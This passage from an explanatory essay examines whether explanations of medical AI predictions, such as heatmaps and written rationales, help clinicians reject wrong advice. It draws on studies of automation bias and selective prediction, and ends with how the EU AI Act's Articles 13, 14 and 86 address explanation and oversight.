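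People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is competent. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports an argument by Babic and colleagues that post hoc explanations give people a false impression of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding". Other researchers use the term "white box paradox" for persuasive explanations that increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*

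### The same rise in agreement can help or harm

When doctors agree with a model more often, that is good if the model is right and bad if it is wrong. As an invented example, suppose doctors use a model to help answer a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 patients. Without explanations, they agree with the model 85% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong.

A persuasive explanation raises both rates by 10 points, to 95% and 60%. An informative explanation raises agreement to 90% when the model is right and lowers it to 30% when the model is wrong. The table shows how many patients the doctors would get right.

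| | Model right for 900 patients | Model right for 300 patients |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 815 | 605 |
| Persuasive explanation | 895 | 565 |
| Informative explanation | 880 | 760 |

If the model is right in a share p of cases, and an explanation raises agreement by d whether the model is right or wrong, the doctors' accuracy changes by

pd − (1 − p)d = (2p − 1)d

The change is positive if the model is right more than half the time and negative if less than half. With d = 0.1, the doctors gain 80 correct answers if the model is right for 900 patients and lose 40 if it is right for 300.

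Trust is better calibrated when the gap between the two rates of agreement is larger. In this example, the gap is 35 points with no explanation, 35 with the persuasive explanation and 60 with the informative one. But in a trial where the model was right for 900 patients, the persuasive explanation would perform slightly better. A trial with a good model can therefore favour an explanation that would do harm if the model became unreliable, for instance at a new hospital.

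Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argue that many encouraging studies had this weakness. In the studies they reviewed, explanations brought people closer to the accuracy of a system that was better than they were. In one, people detecting fake hotel reviews were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with the AI's help, but they would have reached 87.0%, the AI's own accuracy, by always agreeing with it.

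Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88%, which was not significantly different. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

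The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explanations improved accuracy by 5%, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious to people. The researchers also analysed 409 participants' comments on how they had used the AI. Only 17 mentioned using explanations to check its reasoning, and 29 said they used them to read faster.

### Studies in which explanations helped

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

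In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong. Two of them are also among the five studies in which explanations improved performance overall, as in the invented example. The average gain in those two studies is real but depends on how often the model was right.

Some of the differences between results come from how the studies were designed. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the participants received only correct advice, so anything that made them agree more often would have improved their accuracy. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay people interpreted radiology reports using model predictions that were sometimes wrong, and their decisions were more accurate when they had explanations. This result is more encouraging,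 although an average gain can come entirely from cases where the model was right.

The kind of explanation also matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations of the features behind a particular prediction than with explanations of the model in general. The evidence for heatmaps is weaker. In a trial summarised in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps as well, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review rated only about one in six of its studies as at low risk of bias.

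Explanations written by language models have similar problems. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which such explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained a fair number of errors.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI advice, but even experts are vulnerable. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diseases in which explanations led lay people to rely more on wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists deliberately wrong AI ratings for 12 of 40 mammograms. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

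With an accurate model, the total harm may be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the AI was wrong in only 120. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93 of the 120, but this doesn't by itself show blind trust, because in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the AI. They changed from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in only 12 cases, and from a wrong answer to a right one in 477.

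When the pathologists had originally been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer at least 31% of the time. The AI was wrong in 120 cases, and the pathologists had already been wrong in at least 81 of those, which leaves at most 39 where they had been right. The harm was small because the AI was rarely wrong, not because the pathologists were good at resisting wrong advice. A biased model would be wrong more often and so could do more harm.

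### Hiding predictions that may be wrong

If clinicians can't reliably spot a bad prediction, a system could withhold it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three conditions as the JAMA study. On judgements where the model was usually wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. For another group, the researchers replaced these predictions with a message that the model "defers to you".

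Withholding predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians failed to give needed treatment more often than they did without AI. Some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to acknowledge beforehand that it wasn't. The test favored the method because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and a biased model may assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

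### The case against explanations at the bedside

Two years before the JAMA study, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that doctors shouldn't rely on current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. They think that, for a single patient, these methods are unlikely to fulfil people's hopes that explanations will build trust, show how a system reached its output and reduce bias.

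They argue in part that a heatmap shows which part of an image a model used but not what it used there, so the reader has to supply the meaning. People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used. The JAMA study suggests that the problem goes further, because clinicians still relied on the biased model's predictions even though its heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs and so needed less interpretation.

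Ghassemi and colleagues oppose making explanations a condition for using a model. They recommend careful testing on data from inside and outside the hospital instead. This is close to the argument that tested reliability is enough, and it has the same weakness, because testing on past records would not have exposed the asthma rule.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) accepts some of the criticisms but argues that clinical testing alone can't prevent people from losing control of the systems they use. People may well need some insight into a system to control it, but the experiments suggest that the explanations clinicians now get often don't give them that control.

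The two sides disagree less about what developers and auditors should do. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, says that explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can compare hundreds of explanations and ask a specialist what a highlighted area means. A false alarm takes up some of her time, but a doctor who wrongly rejects a prediction may harm a patient.

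In the apartment experiments, the researchers saw from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms and designed an apartment to exploit this, but participants who had the same formula in front of them while pricing that apartment mostly didn't correct for it enough. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives a medical example, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many hospital records. A closer look showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. An engineer can remove that entry before anyone uses the model.

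Explanations can mislead developers too. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. Developers still have an advantage, because they can test a suspicion before anyone depends on the model.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has three articles on explanation and oversight of high-risk systems:

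- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and known risks.
- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.
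- Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation if an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires a particular kind of explanation, such as a heatmap. Article 13 is mostly about information for the organisation using the system, while Article 86 is about the person affected by a decision.

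An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties in Articles 13 and 14. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product law, including medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so an X-ray model sold in 2027 could remain exempt for years.

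The duties for medical devices may also narrow. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that the political deal behind the amendment included a way to limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already has similar ones.

The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amendment didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains it, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so people may not be able to use the right before December 2027. The right also covers only Annex III uses. These include emergency triage, but a patient whose doctor used an ordinary diagnostic device would usually have no right to an explanation under this article.

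Article 14 covers the over-reliance that the JAMA study measured, but clinicians can be aware of over-reliance and still not resist it. Jackson and colleagues' review includes two studies that compared clinicians' knowledge of AI with their performance. Neither found a benefit, and one found harm. A hospital might satisfy much of Article 14 by giving its staff heatmaps and a training session, but the evidence gives little reason to expect that they would catch a biased model. A developer could test this by including deliberately wrong predictions in a trial and counting how many the staff rejected.

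Article 86 might work better for some errors, because the person affected knows things that the organisation doesn't. A loan applicant who learns that a low income counted against her can tell whether the bank recorded the wrong figure. She would be much less likely to notice that the model had learned a misleading pattern from other people's records. Trials with clinicians can't show how often people would catch either kind of error in decisions about themselves.
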